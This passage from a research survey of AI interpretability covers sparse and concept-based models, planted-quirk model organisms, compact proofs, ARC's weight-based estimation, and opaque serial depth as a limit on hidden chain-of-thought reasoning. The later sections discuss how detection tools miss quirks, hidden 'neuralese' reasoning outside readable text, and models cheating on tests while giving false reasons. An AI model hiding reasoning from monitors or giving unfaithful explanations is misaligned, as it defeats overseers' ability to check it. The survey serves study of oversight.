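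This limit is geometric, so better engineering won't remove it. But the argument doesn't establish how large the penalty must be, and Gao and colleagues give no estimate. A wire is much smaller than a multiplier, so the penalty could be modest if n is small. The argument also concerns how much arithmetic a chip can do per unit of area, and a sparse network needs less arithmetic than a dense one of the same size.

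The figure of 16 also depends on how Nvidia chose to divide up the chip, so it does not measure the geometric limit. Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Graphics chips built for video games happened to suit neural networks made of dense matrices, and the success of those networks gave chipmakers a reason to add circuits for dense matrices. This history could have gone differently. Designers could give more of a future chip to sparse arithmetic, which would recover some of the lost speed, but not the part lost to wiring.

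The geometric argument also applies only if the nonzero weights can be anywhere. Tensor cores can already take advantage of a regular pattern in which at least two weights in every group of four are zero. That can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually gained less. They report how this pattern affects speed but not readability. If a network can stay readable with its zeros in a pattern that suits the chip, much of the physical obstacle disappears.

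Limits on wiring can make networks easier to read. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave each neuron a position in space and penalised long connections in the loss. If a network has to find the distance between x and y and, separately, between u and v, the ordinary loss doesn't penalise connections between the neurons for the two tasks, as long as their effects cancel out. The length penalty favours two separate groups of neurons with short connections. On several simple tasks, the trained networks separated into modules that people could recognise in a diagram.

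Short wires also use less energy and space on a chip, so keeping connections short can make a network both easier to read and more efficient to run. However, these networks were small and their tasks were simple, and modelling language may require more long connections than computing a formula does.

### Sparse activity and cheaper conversions

Another approach limits how many neurons can be active and leaves the weights unconstrained. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on short children's stories. Each layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations pass anything on for each token.

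They measured readability much as others have done for dictionary entries. A language model described each neuron, then used only that description to pick out text that would activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with a similar loss and 0.667 for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Most of the improvement therefore came from sparsity rather than the extra neurons.

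The score should be treated with some caution, because dictionaries with random directions have scored about as well on a similar test of descriptions. In that case, though, it was doubtful that the model used the directions at all, whereas these neurons are working parts of the model. Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep at least 95% of the predicted word's original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

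They then trained a dense layer with fewer neurons to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron ended up mixing the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. Like the two distance networks, the two layers computed roughly the same function, but this model had learned from real sentences. The sparse layer was easier to understand, so the opacity that compression added was not inherent in the function.

Sparse activity moderately increased the number of neurons these small models needed. From a curve fitted to the losses of 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. Their model still has to calculate all 8,192 activations before selecting the top eight, which limits the reduction in computation. The method also does not simplify attention.

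Attention may be simpler to make sparse after training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a method for doing this to a finished transformer without increasing its original loss. That would avoid training a sparse model from scratch, though according to the paper, sparse circuits are not complete explanations.

Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. This is a fairly weak test, because those autoencoders miss so much.

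To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and linked the two at each layer with simple translators called bridges. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. If bridges work for larger models, a company could keep its efficient dense model and train a sparse one that covers only a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. The result is preliminary and comes from two tasks in a four-layer model.

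### Models built from named concepts

A larger model built for interpretability is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. It has 8.4 billion weights and passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 concepts that people have named. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's own paper, describes the layer's output in three parts:

output = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

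A person can see how strongly each known concept contributes. But the unknown concepts aren't named in advance, and the remainder isn't a concept at all. If these two parts carry much of the information, the known concepts won't explain the answer.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) included Steerling-8B in tests of whether interpretability methods could correct a language model's errors. According to its title, they could not, despite "near-perfect internal representations". Correcting an error is a different goal from explaining it, but a failed correction can cast doubt on an explanation. If changing the concept that supposedly caused an answer doesn't change the answer, either the change was too small or something else caused the answer.

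Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how models are designed. They call a model interpretable to a person if it uses concepts as the person does, bases its output only on those concepts, and combines them in ways the person can follow. They report that language models built to meet these conditions matched equivalent opaque models.

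However, the conditions don't cover how a model decides that a concept applies. A network could meet all three and classify an object as an apple because it is small and round, even though thousands of unreadable neurons determined that it was round. Rudin's bird classifier had the same gap. For some purposes, though, an explanation of the last step is enough.

### One behaviour, many trainings

Training can also unintentionally change how readable a model is. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have some odd behaviour to test whether interpretability tools detect it. The team gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

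They made 61 such models using seven training methods. Some learned from example conversations, some from documents that mentioned the quirk indirectly, and some from pairs of better and worse answers. In the most realistic method, the researchers included the quirk in the data for one stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, because the tools might otherwise find the stronger quirks more easily.

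The tools' success still varied widely with the training method. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It was among the least successful on models that had learned their quirk through the realistic method. No training method consistently produced the most readable models across quirks, tools and base models. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation was probably not just chance.

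Copying a quirk into another model made it even harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on the original models' answers, using a different base model each time. The activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the copies. They suggest that the original training texts had an unnatural style that left an obvious mark on the original models, which the copies did not pick up.

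These results are about detection, and a quirk that a tool misses may still have a short explanation. Models that show a quirk equally often may also differ in other ways. But the results show that a model's behaviour doesn't determine how easily current tools can read it. They also weaken some of the evidence that those tools work, since many earlier tests added quirks using methods that Szablewski and colleagues found make them easier to detect.

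## Small networks that remain unexplained, and estimates made from weights, 2024–2026

Researchers can test whether people can read a network by planting a quirk in it, or by checking whether an explanation of the network is good enough to prove something about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They worked out how the transformers did it, then used the explanation to prove that each one is right at least a certain share of the time.

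These transformers have a single attention head and no ordinary neurons. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so for the input 49, 49, 50, 49 the 50 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 49s together. On average, the transformers are right 99.92% of the time.

Anyone can prove that figure by running a transformer on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof has to use the explanation. For instance, the structure of the head guarantees that the transformer gets an input right if it gets a certain set of simpler inputs right, each with at most three different numbers. There are far fewer of those to check. The average results for four kinds of proof were:

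| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The trick depends on knowing which parts of the network hardly vary. Suppose a proof needs the minimum total of two quantities that both depend on a number y. The first is 10 when y is 0 and 0 when y is 1, and the second is the reverse. The total is always 10, but minimising each quantity separately guarantees only 0. If the second quantity depends on almost nothing except y, we can add its average for each y to the first before minimising, and recover the 10.

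The shorter proofs required more understanding but proved less, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves 10,000 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum will typically be about 1, but it could be as large as 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors mostly cancel out.

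If they are right, short proofs about large networks may be impossible even where good explanations exist. "The leftovers look random, so they mostly cancel" is a sensible explanation, but it proves nothing about the worst case. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends using compact proofs to score explanations, since more accurate explanations give tighter guarantees and simpler ones give shorter proofs.

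### A network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control, helped to fund the work on proofs and has since tried a looser standard. It now looks for what it calls a mechanistic estimate, a good estimate of a network's performance deduced from the weights and structure rather than from sampled runs. In January 2026 the center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks to practise on, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters.

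One of them has ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which is simply the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it takes in one number at a time and applies the same weights at each step. After a rescaling that doesn't affect the output, its two hidden neurons compute

first step: a = ReLU(x₀), b = ReLU(−x₀)

second step: a′ = ReLU(x₁ − pa + qb), b′ = ReLU(−x₁ + ra − sb)

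If p, q, r and s were all 1, the second step would give a′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and b′ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁), because a − b is always x₀. These are the same two neurons that compute the distance between two numbers, and which one is positive shows which number is smaller. The researchers built this version by hand, and it always gives the right answer.

Training found something less tidy, with p and s at most 1, and q and r at least 1. The network's answer depends on Δ, its score for the second position minus its score for the first, which should be positive when x₀ is larger than x₁. Each neuron is either on or off, so the possible inputs fall into six regions, like slices of a pie around the point (0, 0). Within each one, Δ follows a single linear formula:

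| x₀ | Neurons on after the second step | Δ is proportional to | Region contains the line x₀ = x₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | b′ | rx₀ − x₁ | No |
| Positive | Both | almost x₀ − x₁ | Yes |
| Positive | a′ | px₀ − x₁ | No |
| Negative | a′ | qx₀ − x₁ | No |
| Negative | Both | almost x₀ − x₁ | Yes |
| Negative | b′ | sx₀ − x₁ | No |

The network is always right in the four regions where only one neuron is on. In the first row, for example, b′ is on alone only when x₁ is less than px₀. Then x₁ is less than x₀, and therefore less than rx₀, so Δ is positive, which is correct.

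Mistakes can happen only in the other two regions. There the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ match to about one part in 2¹¹, so the line where the network changes its answer is tilted away from x₀ = x₁ by about 1/2¹² of a radian. Each of the two regions therefore contains a thin wedge of wrong answers. The test inputs come from a bell curve that favours no direction, so the error rate is the wedges' share of the full circle:

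2 × (1/2¹²) ÷ 2π = 1/(2π × 2¹¹), or about 1 in 13,000.

The deduced rate is close to the measured one. Deducing it took a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center uses what it calls surprise accounting to decide whether this is a full explanation. For each fact about the weights that the explanation relies on and that could have turned out otherwise, we add its improbability in bits. A fact with a one-in-two chance adds one bit, and one with a one-in-2¹¹ chance adds 11. We also add any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation.

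For the ten-parameter network, the costs are:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each region with one neuron on;
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains, because the deduced error rate is nearly exact. (The 4 bits seem redundant. According to the table, the larger coefficient depends only on whether p, q, r or s is above 1, which the first 14 bits already cover.)

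An explanation counts as full if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that went into the weights, with both measured in bits. The idea is that training had to make some unlikely things true of the weights for the network to work, and a full explanation should need only those. The researchers think 40 bits of surprise plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. Nobody measured the selection directly, so the comparison is partly a matter of judgement.

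### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking regions one by one quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. The ten-parameter network computes four activations per input, which allows 2⁴ = 16 on/off patterns, and only six occur. The next network the researchers studied has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, and it finds the second-largest of three numbers. It computes 12 activations per input, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 patterns.

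They reduced the work by finding approximate symmetries, so one check could cover several regions. Their estimates of the network's 98.5% accuracy were about as efficient as sampling. They believe they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure than with the first one. They also used what they learned to build an improved version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

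The third network has 432 parameters. It uses 16 hidden neurons to find the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It computes 160 activations per input, which allows about 10⁴⁸ patterns. Most of these may never occur, but checking regions one by one is hopeless, so the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable job. They found five. The last column below gives their approximate values after the network has read 3, 9, 7 and 5:

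| Neuron | What it roughly computes | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 9 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds that | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 4 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the number one place back | 4 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the number two places back | 2 |

Leaving out the 7 makes no difference, but leaving out the 9 lowers the result from 4 to 2. So the 9 must be the largest number, and the second-largest must be 2 more than the latest number, which makes it 7. The researchers extended this idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

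The researchers could not explain the trained network in the same way. Most of the other 11 neurons have many more connections, and few of them match anything in the handmade network. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the researchers had no good way to account for the accumulated error. They learned a good deal about the network but could not use that knowledge to estimate its accuracy adequately.

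They therefore posted a challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as sampling can with the same amount of computing. A method has to succeed on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, since one estimate could be right by luck. Other people have posted partial explanations of more neurons, but no one appears to have published a method that meets the challenge. In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still called such estimates for trained networks challenging, "even for tiny models".

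### Is size the problem?

Running the 432-parameter network once takes 2,880 multiplications and about as many additions. At one operation a second, a person could do this in under two hours, while computing one token from a large language model would take thousands of years. The small network therefore comes fairly close to passing Lipton's test of simulatability, but it still lacks a full explanation.

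This network may also be a counterexample to Søgaard's hypothesis that small models are never opaque in this way. Whether it is depends on how much explanation we require. The Alignment Research Center sets a very high standard. Ten thousand sampled runs, which take about 29 million multiplications, would measure the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and an explanation must yield an estimate at least that precise with the same amount of computation. Many people would accept a rougher account of how the network works. A few researchers' failure to explain it also doesn't prove that the task is impossible, especially when the challenge is less than a year old.

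Still, the failure suggests that size is not the only cause of opacity. The networks with 32 and 432 parameters differ mainly in how many activations influence one another over successive steps.

Any programmer can write a few lines of code that find the second-largest of ten numbers. The handmade network is readable and does this more accurately than the trained one, though it is larger, with 22 hidden neurons instead of 16 and 726 parameters instead of 432. The opacity is therefore avoidable on this task, at least for anyone free to replace the trained network. The trained network may be hard to read partly because it is so small. Gao and colleagues found something similar when they widened sparse models and the circuits became smaller.

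The researchers say that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that partial explanations have the same prerequisite, and researchers already have partial explanations for some behaviours of much larger models.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set out the general conjecture behind AlgZoo in 2025. The conjecture is that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than its weights, that lets us estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling would with the same amount of computation.

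In symbols, let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ. The input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. For every kind of network there should be an estimator G, and for every choice of weights θ there should be an explanation π at most a constant number of times as long as θ. For every error tolerance ε, the estimator may run for about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its result must satisfy

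E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

Here E means an average and Var a variance. The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the error we would expect from sampling 1/ε² values of x and averaging the outputs. If ε is 0.01, for example, G gets as much time as 10,000 runs and has to be at least as accurate as 10,000 samples. The context is included because, without it, π could simply contain the network's average output. π is too short to list the average for every context.

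The estimator must also be mechanistic, which the researchers don't formally define. Roughly, it may not assume that the inputs it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has. Suppose a network takes n bits and returns 0 or 1, and an uninformative analysis suggests an average output of 0. If the estimator then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time, it may raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator can reach 1 only if π provides a reason to expect that output on the unchecked inputs.

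An explanation helps most with estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a model does something dangerous only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the dangerous behavior has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating this takes about three million samples, compared with around 10¹⁸ for direct sampling.

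The argument for the conjecture is that large regularities don't happen by accident. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might return 1 for 49% of inputs when a simple analysis predicts 50%. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference is too large to be chance, some structure must explain it. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then only has to include which bits matter. The estimator can check the 1,024 combinations itself, so it needs fewer runs than the sampler.

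### A rival to irreducibility

This example is compatible with computations that nobody can shorten. The 1,024 results have no pattern, and the estimator has to compute every one. The matching sampling principle also doesn't guarantee a shortcut for a single run, so it could be true even if a network is computationally irreducible in Wolfram's sense.

Rule 30 shows how different the two questions are. Nobody has a formula for the pattern it produces from a single 1, but its average behaviour is easy to deduce without sampling. Flipping a cell's left neighbour always flips the cell's next value, so a row of fair coin tosses becomes another row of fair coin tosses, and on average half the cells are 1 at every step. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, list the average behaviour of cellular automata as one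 setting for investigating the conjecture, though most rules will be harder than Rule 30.

The matching sampling principle conflicts with a stronger form of irreducibility, the view that the only way to learn what a system generally does is to run it and watch. Wolfram said we shouldn't expect a general account of why a trained network gets the right answers. According to the principle, such an account always exists and is at most roughly as long as the weights. Wu and colleagues admit that the claim is bold. It would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without having them play.

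The hardest case is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An appendix to the Alignment Research Center's post applies the principle to programs that must stop after a million steps. The principle would then require a single estimator that works for every such program, given an explanation about as long as the program. These include irreducible programs, such as a long run of rule 110. An estimator that could handle all of them could also handle every neural network, because a program can simulate any network.

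In another version, the programs are random and the estimator gets no explanations. This version is easy to believe for the many random programs that do nothing interesting, but some will have intricate structure by chance, and the estimator would have to find that structure without help as it was given more time. Nobody has proved either version.

The appendix also contains a concession that brings the conjecture closer to Wolfram's view. If training amounts to trying random weights until some happen to work, the explanation can consist of that fact alone, and the estimator can assume it without checking. This resembles Wolfram's comparison to a wall built from stones that happened to be lying around. So the principle could hold even for a network that works for no reason a person would find informative. The two views would then differ mainly on how often trained networks are like that,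 which is an empirical question.

### Explanations that only a program can use

The researchers expect algorithms, not people, to read these explanations. They think neural networks generally contain mathematical structures too complex for people to understand fully, so an explanation might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. They describe their approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

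Such an explanation would be too long to satisfy Ayonrinde and Jaburi, and it would leave a bank's model as opaque as before to an applicant who wants to know why it turned her down. But it could make a model less opaque to someone deciding whether it is safe to release, because a program could use the explanation to estimate how often the model would behave dangerously, including in ways never seen in testing.

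The length theorems matter less here, because an explanation as long as the weights can hold every fact the network has stored. The difficulty is finding such an explanation and building an algorithm that can use it.

### Random networks, without running them

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues reported an estimator for the average output of an individual network with random, untrained weights. The network's layers all have the same width n, and its inputs come from a bell curve.

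The method follows a distribution of inputs through the network instead of individual inputs. Suppose a neuron multiplies two independent standard bell-curve inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. The sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The average of ReLU over such a curve is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the neuron's average output is about 1.99. An estimate from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

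A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and a sum of many small random parts roughly follows a bell curve, so the calculation can continue layer by layer. Because the match is only approximate, the method also tracks numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants record how pairs of neurons vary together, and third and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width.

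To reach a squared error of ε² in a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough ε, and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the new method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations.

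The method also did well on rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output would exceed a threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples are useless for estimating probabilities much below one in 5,695, but the method had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that.

The Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, notes that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice because nobody has tuned the code for real hardware. A more basic weakness is that the method loses its advantage in deeper networks. With two hidden layers the advantage was a factor of about 1,000, but with eight, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order was worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers of width n,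 the error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ. If it grows that fast, going from four layers to 32 at the same width would multiply the error by 512 when K is 3.

The center has opened the problem to others through a contest, run with the platform AIcrowd, that allows any method, including sampling. The first networks had eight hidden layers. The next round used 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The blogger jamesrahenry, who followed that round, reported in *predicting a network without running* that well-designed sampling was still the best approach. This evidence is informal, but it fits the known weakness of weight-based estimates on deeper networks.

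Estimators of this general kind also roughly match sampling on some other random problems. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes one such problem, counting the solutions of a random logic puzzle. Exact counting is hard, but that doesn't rule out good estimates here either.

### The step to trained networks

The result on random networks shows that sampling is not always the best way to estimate a network's average behaviour. But a random network has learned nothing, so it has no structure to explain. The method works because the weights are independent and rarely produce large higher-order cumulants, whereas training can make particular cumulants large.

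Suppose three neurons are each +1 or −1, and the third always equals the product of the other two. Any two of them look independent. All three are +1 a quarter of the time, but a method that tracks only averages and pairs would estimate an eighth. A third-order cumulant would reveal the link, but a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million groups of three and about 175 million groups of four. The estimator can't track them all through every layer, so it needs a way to select the ones that matter.

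The researchers compare their plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The next step would be to update the explanation after each small change to the weights during training. If the updates took as long as the training itself, they would double the total computation, an increase the researchers consider small. They tried a version of mechanistic training on tiny random networks, and it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

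Researchers have another reason to watch training instead of waiting for the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody using a fast method could learn more from its code than from its outputs. A network scrambled this way might have an explanation that nobody could find afterwards. This is a worst case, like a hidden trigger built from two large primes, and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces it.

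In June 2026, a member of the Alignment Research Center's team wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the team didn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in weights and giving it to an estimator, as the plan requires. He added that success on simple examples would be a huge win and continued failure "a huge red flag".

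## How architecture limits hidden step-by-step computation, 2026

While the search for structure in weights has stalled on small networks, people who oversee large language models often rely on what the models write. Many models now write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The program feeds this text back into the network one token at a time, so each forward pass can build on the words from earlier passes. The text doesn't explain the weights, but it leaves a written record between passes. If long reasoning has to go through that record, the model's design limits how much step-by-step computation can stay hidden.

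### Why long reasoning passes through words

Modern frontier models have around 100 layers, according to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A model can't solve a problem in one forward pass if the problem needs more sequential steps than those layers can perform. It can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result for the next pass to continue from. AI companies adopted this method because it made models more capable, and the readable record was a by-product.

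In an ordinary transformer, information can get from a high layer back to a low one only as a written token, which carries little information. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, picks each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits. The model's residual stream holds 1,152 16-bit numbers at each position, or 18,432 bits, about a thousand times as many.

Other designs pass intermediate results forward without turning them into text. Coconut, from Meta, feeds the network's final activations straight back into its first layer. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. People often call the activations passed through these loops "neuralese".

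Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer counts as one step. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, its longest chain of dependent steps is 100,000, but at most 100 of them are hidden between one token and the next. If it instead runs the same layers 1,000 times and writes only the answer, all 100,000 steps are hidden. With L layers and T passes through them, the longest hidden chain is L steps in the first case and L × T in the second. A model that computed rule 30 the second way would output only the last row, so a person couldn't check the earlier rows.

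### Counting the hidden steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind turned this comparison into a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat everything a model does for one prompt as a single circuit of simple gates and mark the points that people can read, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to another that doesn't pass through a third. They chose gates over layers because "layer" has no firm definition.

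A gate may combine two numbers, by addition or multiplication for example, or apply a function such as ReLU to one number. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so only the longest chain counts. Adding up eight numbers takes three steps, because four pairs become four sums, then two, then one. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps. For a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons and one output, the count is:

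| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden layer | Multiply, ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four products, ReLU | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four products | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of a reasonable size, since a gigantic table of answers could also be shallow. Finding the shallowest one is probably intractable, so the published values are upper limits, each based on one particular circuit. For Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text they accept, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated:

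| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers have attention that reaches back only 512 tokens, and each adds 169 steps. The other four layers can attend to the whole text and add 181 steps each. Reading in the token and choosing the next one take another 48 steps. The researchers had a language model draft these calculations from the models' code, then checked them by hand. Text length makes little difference, and doubling it adds only eight steps to the smallest model.

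They also wrote a program that does the count in seconds. It misses some shortcuts, so its values for these models are 27–29% higher. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, so they infer that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones. But the comparison is uneven because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it on much shorter text. Scaling Gemma's figure to 28 layers would by itself reduce it to about 6,600.

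Differences between kinds of architecture are far larger. The table below gives their formulas, where D is the width of the network. The last column uses the simpler count of one step per layer, for 100 layers and 1,000 tokens:

| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Simple count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer that writes text | L(log T + log D) | 100 |
| Recurrent layers that pass activations from token to token | (L + T) log D | 1,100 |
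| Whole network fed its own activations, without text | L × T(log T + log D) | 100,000 |
| Text diffusion, which drafts a whole text and repeatedly revises it | One pass, if each draft is readable | 100 |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | No limit from L, T and D | No limit |

Even so, a depth of several thousand steps allows a lot of computation that the model doesn't write out. The claim that models must use words to solve hard tasks rests on the same kind of theory as the depth bound for a single forward pass. That theory concerns problems that grow without limit, so we can't use it to determine which practical tasks need more than 11,662 steps.

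### Deciding which words count

The measure depends heavily on which points in the computation we mark as readable. If we marked every activation, even a model that never wrote a word would have almost no opaque depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the choice to judgement but suggest two criteria. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at that point. The other is whether training pushed the output there to resemble human writing, with little pressure towards anything else.

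In September 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, proposed a more definite rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a point as rooted in natural language if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Nobody has since added other kinds of output, such as raw activations or invented tokens.
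- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the output as a different type of data.

They add that training must not send gradients back through the point, which would treat a word as a number to adjust slightly. Without the third condition, someone could take a model that loops its activations, train one network to turn the activations into paragraphs and another to turn the paragraphs back into activations, and insert both into the loop. Every round would then pass through English, but the English would be a code for the activations, and its ordinary meaning might have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

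By design, the rule excludes most of what happens after the initial training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, doesn't affect the count, and neither do penalties for long reasoning. A chain of thought that has turned into gibberish still counts as rooted in natural language. These exclusions let a company work out the depth from its plans before it trains the model. Sheffield and colleagues accept that the exclusions also make their measure a rough proxy, and they want companies to report it alongside direct tests of how readable the text is.

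The two papers classify some designs differently. A model can feed back a weighted blend of several possible words instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blend as readable because it is still made of ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model's initial training did not include such blends. Over 1,000 steps of reasoning, whether the blend counts as readable changes the measured depth by a factor of 1,000.

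The older and newer versions also count steps differently. In the newer version, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. Computing the distance between x and y takes three steps with the older gates (negate y, add x, remove any minus sign) but one with the newer ones. Changes like this, along with more careful optimisation, lower the limit for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. A depth figure therefore means little without the method used to calculate it, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report their model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

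Sheffield and colleagues find no open model that reasons in text with a depth of more than 17,000 steps. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights active for each token, so a sixteenfold increase in active weights would only double depth. Switching to 1,000 rounds of reasoning in activations would multiply depth by 1,000. The measure is well suited to detecting a change that large, but smaller differences can be misleading. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 steps come from a routine that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers and uses no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues say this routine clearly can't support dangerous hidden reasoning, and they regard the model's high score as a flaw in their definition.

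### What the words leave out

A readable point in a model's computation shows its state at that moment but doesn't explain how the model got there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a text diffusion model whose first draft reads "The answer is 8" and whose next draft reads "The answer is 7". The drafts show that the model's best guess changed, but not why. Chains of thought are usually more informative, because models learn from people's written reasoning and often set out their steps in the same way.

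The steps a model writes may still differ from the ones that produced its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the model's computation, and monitorable if an observer can use it to detect some property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a test. A model may give false reasons for an answer but mention that it cheated, so its chain of thought can be monitorable without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore calls for separate evidence of each.

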